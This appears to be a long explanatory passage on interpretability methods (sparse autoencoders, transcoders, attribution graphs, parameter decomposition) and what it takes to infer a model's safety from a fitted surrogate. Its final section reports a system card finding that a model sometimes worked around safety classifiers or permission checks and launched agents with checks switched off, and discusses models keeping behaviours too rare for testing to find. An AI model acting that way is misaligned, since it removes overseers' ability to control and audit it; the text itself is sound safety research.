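*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* points out that the features a model works with need not form a dictionary for its activations, although sparse dictionary methods assume they do. Suppose an activation is the pair (x, y), and later components read x, y and x + y. The network uses all three variables, and a dot product can read each of them. But the directions for x and y already reconstruct the activation exactly, so adding a latent for x + y would not reduce the reconstruction error.

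### Superposition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, by giving the concepts directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. This hypothesis is the main reason for making the dictionary larger than the layer.

A high-dimensional space can hold many such directions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a dot product of about 1/√d in size, or 0.016 (1/64) for d = 4,096. If 100 concepts are active with strength 1, a dot product used to read one of them also picks up interference of about √99/64, or 0.16, from the others. That is small enough for the concept to be read easily. If 30,000 were active, the interference would be about 2.7, which is larger than the signal. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are active at once, which is why sparsity is assumed. The Astral Codex Ten post *God Help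 Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network that represents 400 features with 30 neurons, with interference increasing as more features share them.

If a network does this, single neurons should be polysemantic, meaning that they are hard to interpret because each one helps represent many concepts. The best-known example is a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported clear examples of superposition in language models, along with neurons that respond to only one thing.

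Anthropic's researchers considered two other remedies for polysemantic neurons before settling on SAEs. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, explains that training a model with a sparser architecture did not prevent such neurons, and that standard dictionary learning methods overfitted. The paper calls the SAE a weak dictionary learning algorithm. An SAE has to compute its sparse code for each activation in one step, while the standard methods search for the best code.

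Superposition would justify a large dictionary with few active latents. It gives no reason to expect that every concept is a single direction.

### What each encoder assumes

SAEs differ mainly in the rule g, and this rule determines which concepts a latent can single out. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) show this in *Projecting Assumptions* by examining the region of activation space where a latent is active.

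| Encoder | Rule for the scores Wh + b | Where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Sets negative scores to zero | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others |
| JumpReLU | Sets scores below a learned threshold to zero | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from all the others |
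| TopK | Keeps the k largest scores | In a group of cones from the origin | Concepts differ in angle and all need the same number of latents |

The first experiment used clusters of points in two dimensions, each representing a concept. A straight line could separate a cluster from the rest if it was far from the origin, but not if it was close. Hindupur and colleagues scored each latent by F1, which combines precision (the share of the latent's activations that fall on its concept) and recall (the share of the concept that the latent covers). On a separable cluster, the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had a perfect F1 of 1. On a cluster near the origin, they never exceeded 0.5. A latent that covered three clusters of equal size, only one of which was its concept, would score exactly 0.5, because its precision would be 1/3 and its recall 1. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters.

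A linear probe fails in the same way on a concept stored as distance from the origin, but anyone who trains one on labelled examples can see its low accuracy. An SAE is trained without labels, so you can't tell from its loss that it has missed a concept.

The second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, varying along 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. A TopK encoder left less than 20% of a cluster's variance unexplained only if k was larger than the cluster's dimension. The 6-dimensional cluster required k = 8. The other encoders could use more latents for the higher-dimensional clusters, and left less than 20% of the variance unexplained on nearly all of them.

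Hindupur and colleagues also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that gives each latent a location and activates it on nearby points. SpaDE had an F1 score of 1 on both kinds of cluster. On a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, its best latents picked out parts of speech perfectly, while the best ReLU and JumpReLU latents did worse. These results are good evidence that two SAEs with similar reconstruction errors can find different concepts, but weak evidence that SpaDE would be better for a large language model. The artificial clusters had exactly the properties SpaDE was built to handle, and all the tests used mutually exclusive concepts.

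### A concept on a circle

All three rules still give each latent one direction and one strength. A concept that goes round in a circle shows what follows from that. Let the activation be

h(θ) = (cos θ, sin θ),

where θ is the time of day or the day of the week as an angle. The dictionary has m evenly spaced directions.

If only one latent may be active, the best choice is the direction closest to h. If the angle between them is u, the best strength is cos u and the error is sin u. The error is largest when h is halfway between two neighboring directions, where u = π/m and the error is sin(π/m). This maximum is 0.71 with 4 directions and 0.26 with 12, and it takes at least 32 directions to bring it below 0.1.

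If two latents may be active, four directions are enough for a perfect fit. Pointing them east, north, west and south gives, for a point in the north-east quarter,

h = cos θ · (east) + sin θ · (north),

and similarly for the other quarters. The reconstruction error is zero everywhere, but no latent stands for a position on the circle. The "east" latent is active on half of it, and its strength is 0.5 both at 60° and at −60°. Someone who looked at the examples that activate it might see both noon and 8 p.m., or both Monday and Thursday, and would have to invent a meaning that covers them.

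| Directions | Worst error, one active | Variance explained, one active | Average total strength, two active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.71 | 82% | 1.27 |
| 7 | 0.43 | 94% | 1.07 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 98% | 1.02 |
| 32 | 0.10 | 99.7% | 1.00 |

The last column is the sparsity penalty, without the factor λ, for the dictionaries that rebuild the circle exactly. The penalty falls as the number of directions grows. An SAE with spare latents therefore has a lower loss when it divides the circle into smaller pieces, even though four directions already rebuild it exactly.

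The fit is also not unique. Rotating all four directions by the same angle gives another dictionary with zero error and, if the points are spread evenly, the same average penalty of 1.27. Infinitely many dictionaries can be made this way, and more data would not help choose between them.

### Days, years and colours

Language models have representations like this. Bhalla and colleagues plotted Llama's activations for days of the week, years, temperatures, ages and colours, and found smooth curves and surfaces, with the days in a circle. They call these shapes manifolds, but admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". The shapes also affect the output. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly.

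They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the whole shape, as the four directions do for the circle. In shattering, each latent covers its own piece of the shape and few are active at once, as with twelve directions and one active latent. In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

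On artificial data built from 48 known shapes, SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents per input and did worse with more or fewer. The tests on Llama covered five SAE designs and included only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. None of the designs typically captured the manifolds. Adding latents kept increasing the share of a manifold's variance that was explained, even when there were already many more latents than the manifold had dimensions. Most SAEs divided the years between latents for the decade and latents for the last digit, which were active every tenth year.

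Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by whether they tend to be active on the same inputs or to exclude each other, after allowing for how often each is active. This recovered the groups for temperature, colour and political leaning, and revealed a new one for degrees of measurement error in scientific text. Comparing the latents' directions did not work, because directions that describe one concept need not be similar. The four directions for the circle, for example, are at right angles or opposite to one another.

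Bhalla and colleagues see their results partly as a defence of SAEs. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its latents together must preserve the shape of the representation, and the problem is that researchers read them one at a time. On this view, many attempts to steer a model with a single latent fail because a push along one direction moves the activation off the curve. The defence is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the original promise that each latent would have its own meaning. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents afterwards a workaround, because latents with mixed roles make the groups unreliable.

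### What the sum leaves out

The most direct test of misfit is to replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model. Researchers often report the result as "loss recovered", measured against deleting the activations, which makes the fit look better than it is. Suppose a model's loss is 1.5, deleting the activations raises it to 11.5, and using the reconstruction raises it to 2.0. The SAE then recovers 95% of the loss, but the geometric mean of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 39%.

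In 2024, Bushnaq proposed a more informative measure, the compute needed to train a model to the same loss as the one with the SAE inserted. By that measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the compute. The estimate depends on extrapolated scaling curves, and Neel Nanda replied that the right curve is hard to find. But Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had reported a similar figure earlier in 2024, when inserting an SAE with 16 million latents made GPT-4 perform like a model trained with about 10% of its compute. These figures are for an SAE at a single layer, while tracing a circuit through SAE latents requires SAEs at several layers at once.

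The same rise in loss may also reflect more damage in a larger model. Bushnaq argues that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits could still leave enough to predict the most common words. Nobody has measured this, but it is a reason not to assume that an SAE with a small effect on the loss has kept the rare computations a safety researcher might care about.

Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that the part of the activation an SAE fails to reconstruct is largely systematic. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in its length. The SAE was therefore repeatedly leaving out some of the same structure, which matters more than random noise would.

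### Latents with holes in them

Even without reconstruction error, a latent can fail to represent what the examples that activate it most strongly suggest. In 2024 Chanin and colleagues described one such failure, which they call absorption. One of their latents seemed to detect words that begin with S, but it did not activate on "short" because a latent for the word "short" represented that information instead.

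The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Let p be a unit vector for "begins with S" and q a unit vector at right angles to it for everything else specific to "short". Most words that begin with S have the activation p, and "short" has p + q. A dictionary with separate latents for p and q reconstructs "short" with two active latents and a total strength of 2. If the second latent points along (p + q)/√2 instead, that latent alone can reconstruct "short" with a strength of 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word exactly, but the one whose "begins with S" latent is inactive on "short" has the lower penalty.

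Absorption is likely wherever one concept implies another, because the general concept is then present whenever the specific one is. For example, a latent for deception might not activate on a particular kind of deception that has its own latent. Someone who examined only the texts that activate the general latent would find them all deceptive and miss this failure. To detect it, they would need independently labelled examples of deception.

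### Different seeds and random networks

The dictionary an SAE learns depends on its random starting weights as well as the data. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on the same MLP in Llama 3 8B, using different random seeds, and found that the SAEs shared only about 30% of their latents.

This has at least two possible explanations. One is that different dictionaries divide the same shape at different points, as the circle suggests, which would be harmless. Bhalla and colleagues favour this explanation. Another is that the model may contain more concepts than the dictionary has room for, so each run learns a different selection. Either way, finding a latent for a concept in one SAE is weak evidence that the concept is a basic unit of the model, and not finding one is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. Anyone who wants to base a claim on a latent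 can check it by retraining with a few other seeds, though this takes a lot of compute for large dictionaries.

A latent's clear meaning may also come from the text rather than from anything the model learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists SAEs among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. As with probes, the structure can come from the words themselves, which are sparse because each position contains one word out of many thousands. An SAE trained on a random network's activations can therefore find latents for particular words or topics.

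Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation. But the usual summary scores, which average reconstruction quality or readability over a whole dictionary, often can't show whether an SAE has found any of these latents. Even SAEs with good average scores therefore still need the comparison with random networks that researchers already use for probes.

### Against a plain probe

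Someone who already knows which concept they want and has labelled examples can train a linear probe instead of using an SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two approaches on 113 datasets in 2025. They chose conditions in which a dictionary of ready-made concepts should help, such as few examples, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. SAE latents did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods did not consistently improve on the ordinary methods alone.

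There is a similar dispute about steering. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, even simple baselines did better than SAEs. The title of a later paper states that SAEs can "outperform simple baselines". Results like these depend on how researchers choose the latent to steer with, as well as on the dictionary.

The comparison is a little unfair, because the main attraction of SAEs is that they need no labels. A probe can only test for a concept that somebody has thought of, while an SAE produces thousands of candidate concepts, some of which have been surprising or useful. In 2024 Anthropic scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model, and found latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, sycophantic phrases and Hebrew script. Hindupur and colleagues cite latents in protein models that correspond to binding sites, and Bhalla and colleagues mention an SAE that helped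 to identify candidate biomarkers in a model of gene regulation. People can check each of these candidates by other means, and an SAE can suggest them without being complete or unique.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool in June. By December, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), the company's interpretability team no longer focused on fully understanding networks by decomposing them into interpretable components, and instead gave priority to uses in present-day safety work.

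### Back to single neurons

Several researchers argued in late 2026 that SAEs had been unnecessary because a network's own neurons are interpretable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata attributes the early evidence for superposition to flaws in old architectures and to weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret, but after changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, Cammarata could interpret 99% to 100% of them. The neuron that responded to cats and cars turned out to detect a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review.

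Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so a neuron with one job for each sign counts as two clean poles. An automated OpenAI study in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing of jobs to a single job growing during training. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

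The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata acknowledges, and on how many of the weaker activations are included. An inventive enough person can also connect almost any two things with an explanation by growth. It would be more convincing if raters compared real neurons with artificial ones that mix the activations of unrelated neurons, without knowing which were real.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran firmer tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Deleting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. A second model used these descriptions to tell passages where a neuron fires from random text, and was right 95% of the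 time. That contrast is easy because, for a Colorado neuron, most random passages have nothing to do with Colorado. In a harder test, they deleted a neuron and used its description to simulate its strong activations, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. They say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same sparsity test to 23 open models. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons on each token but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The model that Tigges and colleagues tested also looks less sparse if one includes the expert that is always switched on, because their rule then keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

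*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs and that about 100 neurons are enough to control subject–verb agreement. This need not conflict with the previous result, because the two are about different queries. One behaviour may depend on 100 neurons even if predicting every next word in a text takes hundreds of thousands.

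Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons do instead of what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron is polysemantic in its inputs but does one thing to the output. Describing it by its output better predicts what it will do to the model's answer, but an auditor who sees the neuron fire still can't tell whether the text is about hacking or the Bible.

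### A sum of neurons

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. Each MLP neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, and these vectors can't all be at right angles if there are more neurons than dimensions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 458,752 MLP neurons and a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. Many SAEs take their activations from the residual stream, where both sides could agree that directions overlap.

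Reading a model through its neurons therefore still describes it as a sum of directions. This sum has no reconstruction error, since the network itself computes it, and it doesn't depend on the random seed used to train a dictionary. But many more terms are active, and leaving out the weak ones brings back some error. The problem of the circle also remains, because if a day of the week is a position on a curve, several neurons may each cover part of the curve, just as several latents do.

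Some are not persuaded that the change makes much difference. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems easier. It also reports an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that more than 99.99% of what happens inside the best models is still not understood. Both this estimate and Cammarata's 90% could be right, because describing each neuron does not yet explain what hundreds of thousands of them compute together.

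For safety work, the alternatives to neurons are the same as the alternatives to SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap detected harmful text with neurons they had picked without any training. The neurons generally did better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as trained methods did, and neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model.

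## Replacement models and attribution graphs

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a layer's activations, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input. Researchers can therefore replace a network's MLPs with transcoders and run the result, which they call a replacement model. Because this surrogate can be run, its errors are easy to measure, but it can also match the network's output through a different mechanism.

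### Building a model that can stand in

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as SAEs. Their main advantage is in tracing circuits. With SAEs, an MLP sits between the latents of one layer and those of the next, and its nonlinearity makes the effect of each latent depend on the others. Transcoders avoid this problem because their latents replace the MLP.

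Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent takes its input at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the strengths of that layer's latents are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

and the predicted MLP output is

ŷ(ℓ) = W_dec(1→ℓ) a(1) + … + W_dec(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

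The training loss is like an SAE's, summed over the layers. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from 2024, had 30 million latents, with about 235 active per token, and a normalised error of 21.7%.

In the replacement model, the attention layers run as usual and the transcoder supplies every MLP output. Errors accumulate because a mistake in one layer changes the input to the next, and the transcoder wasn't trained on such inputs. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with at least 80% confidence, so the 50% isn't an estimate for ordinary text.

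### A graph for one prompt

A surrogate that disagrees with the network half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its activations.
2. Compute which transcoder latents are active on them.
3. Add the transcoder's error, y − ŷ, back to each predicted MLP output as a constant.
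4. Freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation factors at their recorded values.

The local model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but only because the error terms make up any difference. The two models' outputs may diverge on even slightly different prompts.

With attention and normalisation frozen, the latents affect one another linearly. This makes it possible to draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active latents, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The edge from a latent s to a later node t is

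A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the strength of s and w(s→t) is its effect on t per unit of strength, added up over every route through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The edges into a latent sum to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active. The additive surrogate is thus exact for each latent's input, as long as nothing that was frozen would have changed.

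Even a short prompt can produce an attribution graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. Researchers then manually group latents with similar roles.

Error terms have edges going out but none coming in, so we cannot trace a path back past one. In an example graph for the word "telephone", about 61% of the influence on the output traced back through latents to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the prompt. On unusual text, error terms can dominate the graph. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal.

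### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Two-digit addition suits this method because researchers can run all 10,000 problems and see exactly when each latent is active. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found several parallel paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the path that handles the last digits, a latent that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Other paths add the numbers approximately and lead to latents for sums near 92, and the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

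The "6 and 9" latent works like an entry in a lookup table, and a short argument explains why such a step has to exist. Suppose that a single latent tried to detect "the sum is 5" directly from separate information about the two numbers. Its input would be r(x) + s(y), and

[r(1) + s(4)] + [r(2) + s(3)] = [r(1) + s(3)] + [r(2) + s(4)].

If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both exceed the threshold, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must exceed it too, so the latent would also activate on a wrong sum. An MLP neuron has the same limitation, so the original model also needs an intermediate step.

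To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of groups of latents and observed the effect in Haiku itself. Reversing the latents for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, left the approximate sum mostly intact and changed the answer to 98. The experiment supports the separation into paths better than it supports any exact account of the arithmetic. For example, the 8 could be the last digit of 9 + 9, but the same reasoning predicts 92 when the latents for "ends in 9" are reversed, and Haiku answered 91.

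The researchers also mislabelled some latents when they looked only at ordinary text. For example, they thought the "6 and 9" latent represented sums ending in 5, and found the mistake when they checked it on the full set of addition problems. There is no similarly complete set of examples for refusals or lies.

### What the interventions confirm

Across 20 prompts, one latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first latent in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also applied the same perturbations to the original model and the local replacement model and compared the resulting changes. One layer after the perturbation, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

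Some of the agreement is automatic, because the experiments held attention fixed, as the graph does, and also fixed the MLP outputs in the layers where the researchers intervened. A direct effect of one latent on another within those layers must therefore match the graph. The experiments mainly test whether that effect then changes later latents and the output as predicted. They were also coarse, since the researchers usually changed whole groups of latents and reported the range of layers with the largest effect.

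Changes in the model's answer are better evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Their attribution graph contained a step from Dallas to Texas. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is hard to explain if the model had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin, although they also found such a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

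"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, researchers from Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode have joined Anthropic's researchers in replicating and extending the method.

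### The same output by another route

A replacement model is mechanistically faithful if it computes its outputs in the same way as the original model. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), a preliminary note from Anthropic's team, shows how a transcoder can fit its training data well without being mechanistically faithful.

The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two units per input: |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs learns these units. When Olah made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere, the transcoder learned an extra latent for that input, although the original network processes it like any other.

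The sparsity penalty rewards the extra latent because one memorised pattern can replace three separate units that would otherwise have to be active on the repeated input. For example, a latent with strength ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) that writes (1, 1, 1) gives the correct output on that input. If x₁ falls to 0.5 and no other latent responds, the output becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), while the original network gives (0.5, 1, 1). Someone reading the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the second output depends on the first input. A real language model may itself have memorised a repeated passage, in which case a latent for that passage would be accurate, but reconstruction error can be low whether or not the model memorised it.

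Olah proposes fixing this by comparing the models' Jacobians as well as their outputs. The Jacobian is the table of how fast each output changes with each input. On the repeated input, each of the original's first three outputs changes only with its own input, while the memorised latent makes all three change together. Penalising this difference removed the latent from the toy model. In effect, the penalty adds queries about small changes to the input, which distinguish two surrogates that the old queries could not. Olah doubts that matching the Jacobian exactly is the right goal for real networks, because superposition would blur their Jacobians.

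Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out intermediate steps. Suppose layer 1 derives B from A, and layer 2 derives C from B. A single latent that detects A can write both B and C, which uses one fewer active latent but removes the middle step from the graph. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small Boolean model with a known mechanism. The transcoder replaced a circuit of several steps with a sum of one-step circuits that matched the original circuit's behaviour.

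Cross-layer transcoders make attribution graphs easier to read by shortening their paths. For an analogy about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. But in the longer graph, latents for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other over several layers, and the shorter graph omitted this interaction. If the original model has this interaction too, the shorter graph is unfaithful, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

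### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information attention heads move between words, but not why they attend to those words. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally". The graph omits the key step, which is that the model attends to that "Sally" only because it followed an earlier "Aunt". Similarly, when Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the list but omits how the model recognised the correct option.

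An attention score depends on a query from the current position and a key from an earlier one, so an explanation has to assign credit to pairs of latents. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of latents, and the relevant computation may be spread over several heads. Two papers from 2026 tackle this problem by decomposing the weights instead of the activations.

### Splitting the weights

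Parameter decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where a piece takes in the part of the activation along v and writes along u. The assumption is that the network needs only a few of these pieces on any one input. Because the pieces add up to the network's own weights, apart from a small remainder that the method tracks, the surrogate keeps the original architecture, including its attention layers.

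The earliest version of parameter decomposition took too much compute and was too sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) made the method more practical, but still only for small models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The decomposition used about 10,000 pieces across 24 matrices, and on average 205 of them mattered for a given token.

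A helper network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 on every token. The researchers then multiply each piece by a number between g and 1, and the output should stay the same whichever numbers they choose. An unimportant piece must not change the output whether it is on, off or partly on, in any combination with the others. Training includes an adversarial search for the combination that changes the output most. This requirement rules out a decomposition in which a separate piece memorises each training text, because switching on the pieces for other texts would ruin the output.

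The requirement matters in practice, as the prompt "The princess lost" shows. The model predicts "her" next with a probability of 0.586, and Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the pieces responsible with and without the adversarial test.

| Search | Pieces kept | Probability of "her", other pieces off | Probability of "her", other pieces set adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial test | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
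| Without | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |

The six pieces can be neatly explained in terms of a female noun and a verb that takes an object. They are enough to produce "her", but they don't include the pieces that suppress other predictions. The researchers suspect that much of the literature on circuits has the same problem, because most searches only test what happens when everything outside the circuit is disabled at once.

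The fit is still far from perfect. With only the important pieces switched on, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 8% to 12% of its training. Lengthening the adversarial search from 20 steps to 160 breaks the decomposition completely. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring full robustness would be too strict, since an adversary can exploit interference from circuitry that the input doesn't use, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

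For attention, the decomposition turns each score into a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query weights and one from the key weights:

score(t, t′) = Σ (v_q · h_t) · c(t − t′) · (v_k · h_t′).

Here h_t and h_t′ are the activations at the two positions, and c is a coupling that depends on the pair, the head and the distance. One pair, active on nearly every token, directs attention to recent words in several heads. Removing its contribution eliminated that attention in all of those heads, so treating each head as a separate unit would have split one mechanism into several.

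*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) used a different method to decompose all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small. In a head that continues repeated sequences, they found a query piece for names and a key piece for words that follow names. Deleting the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. The "Aunt Sally" graph is missing this kind of step, although the key piece responds to words after any name rather than after one particular name.

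Cao and colleagues also decomposed one matrix in each of two larger models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. An AI judge had to pick out the one text in five that didn't activate a given piece, where guessing is right 20% of the time. With pieces from their method, the judge was right 62% of the time on Gemma and 57% on Qwen. With pieces from the adversarial method, it did about as well as guessing (20% and 22%). Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to their training signal, which comes from the matrix's own output and doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers.

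This progress in scale came with a weaker test of mechanism. Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be harmless in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Those scores measure whether pieces have a recognisable meaning and whether editing them has a specific effect. A piece can score well on both and still be memorised, like the extra latent in Olah's toy model. This risk applies here because, as they point out, a transcoder is a special case of their method.

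## From a fitted surrogate to a claim about safety

Suppose a developer fits a surrogate to a new language model, studies it closely and finds no sign of deception or sabotage. The developer would like to conclude that the model itself does neither. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The surrogate agrees with the network on the inputs and interventions that researchers tested.
2. The dangerous behaviour is not in the misfit, the part of the network's behaviour that the surrogate gets wrong.
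3. The agreement carries over to the inputs that the network will receive in deployment.
4. No other surrogate that fits equally well shows the dangerous behaviour.
5. The quantity that researchers measured is the one that the safety claim is about.

Most of these premises correspond to failures that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes: estimation error, misfit, non-identifiability and a mismatch between measurement and claim. The premise about deployment is not on that list, because it concerns a query distribution on which nobody has yet tested the surrogate.

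### Agreement on the tested inputs

A sceptic can object that reported fits often overstate how well a surrogate matches the model. Researchers may test the surrogate on prompts very similar to those they fitted it on, or use a generous measure such as "loss recovered" for sparse autoencoders. In other cases there is no fit to report, because readers add the surrogate afterwards, for example by treating patching effects as separate contributions.

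This objection is the easiest to answer, because ordinary statistics deals with it. Researchers can use fresh prompts, choose the error measure in advance, report intervals, and run the same method on a null model. These checks take too little compute to justify skipping them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several null models that take a single forward pass or less, such as randomly rotating the residual stream at the layer under study, resetting the weights of one block, or shuffling the labels. Researchers can also estimate uncertainty by resampling stored activations.

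### A behaviour on one input in 10,000

A surrogate can fit a network very well on average and still miss a rare behaviour. Suppose a network does something dangerous on 1 input in 10,000. A surrogate that never shows this behaviour but otherwise copies the network perfectly would agree with it on 99.99% of inputs. A surrogate that matches the network on all 225 test prompts, as in the example from the section on circuits, could still disagree with it on about 1.3% of such prompts, which is more than 100 times the rate of the dangerous behaviour.

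Comparing probabilities instead of answers hardly helps. Suppose that on the dangerous inputs the network gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.9, while the surrogate gives it 0.0001. The KL divergence on those inputs is

0.9 ln(0.9/0.0001) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9999) ≈ 7.96,

which is very large, but the average over all inputs is only about 0.0008. The circuit search ACDC, run with a threshold of 0.001, would therefore remove the connection responsible from an otherwise perfect circuit. It would do so even if the test prompts included the behaviour at its natural rate.

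Testing the network directly on random inputs has a similar weakness. The chance that n tests all miss the behaviour is

(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which is 90% for 1,000 tests and 37% for 10,000. It takes 29,956 tests without a single case to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At exactly that rate, a service that answers 10 million requests a day would produce about 1,000 dangerous outputs daily.

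Developers do see rates this low. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for them reports that, in the company's monitored internal use, the model rarely worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rarely launched other agents with the permission checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and in all of them the model was trying to finish the user's task. The card also describes a test of whether the model can intentionally take an action very rarely. A model that could do this reliably might keep a behaviour too rare for random tests to find.

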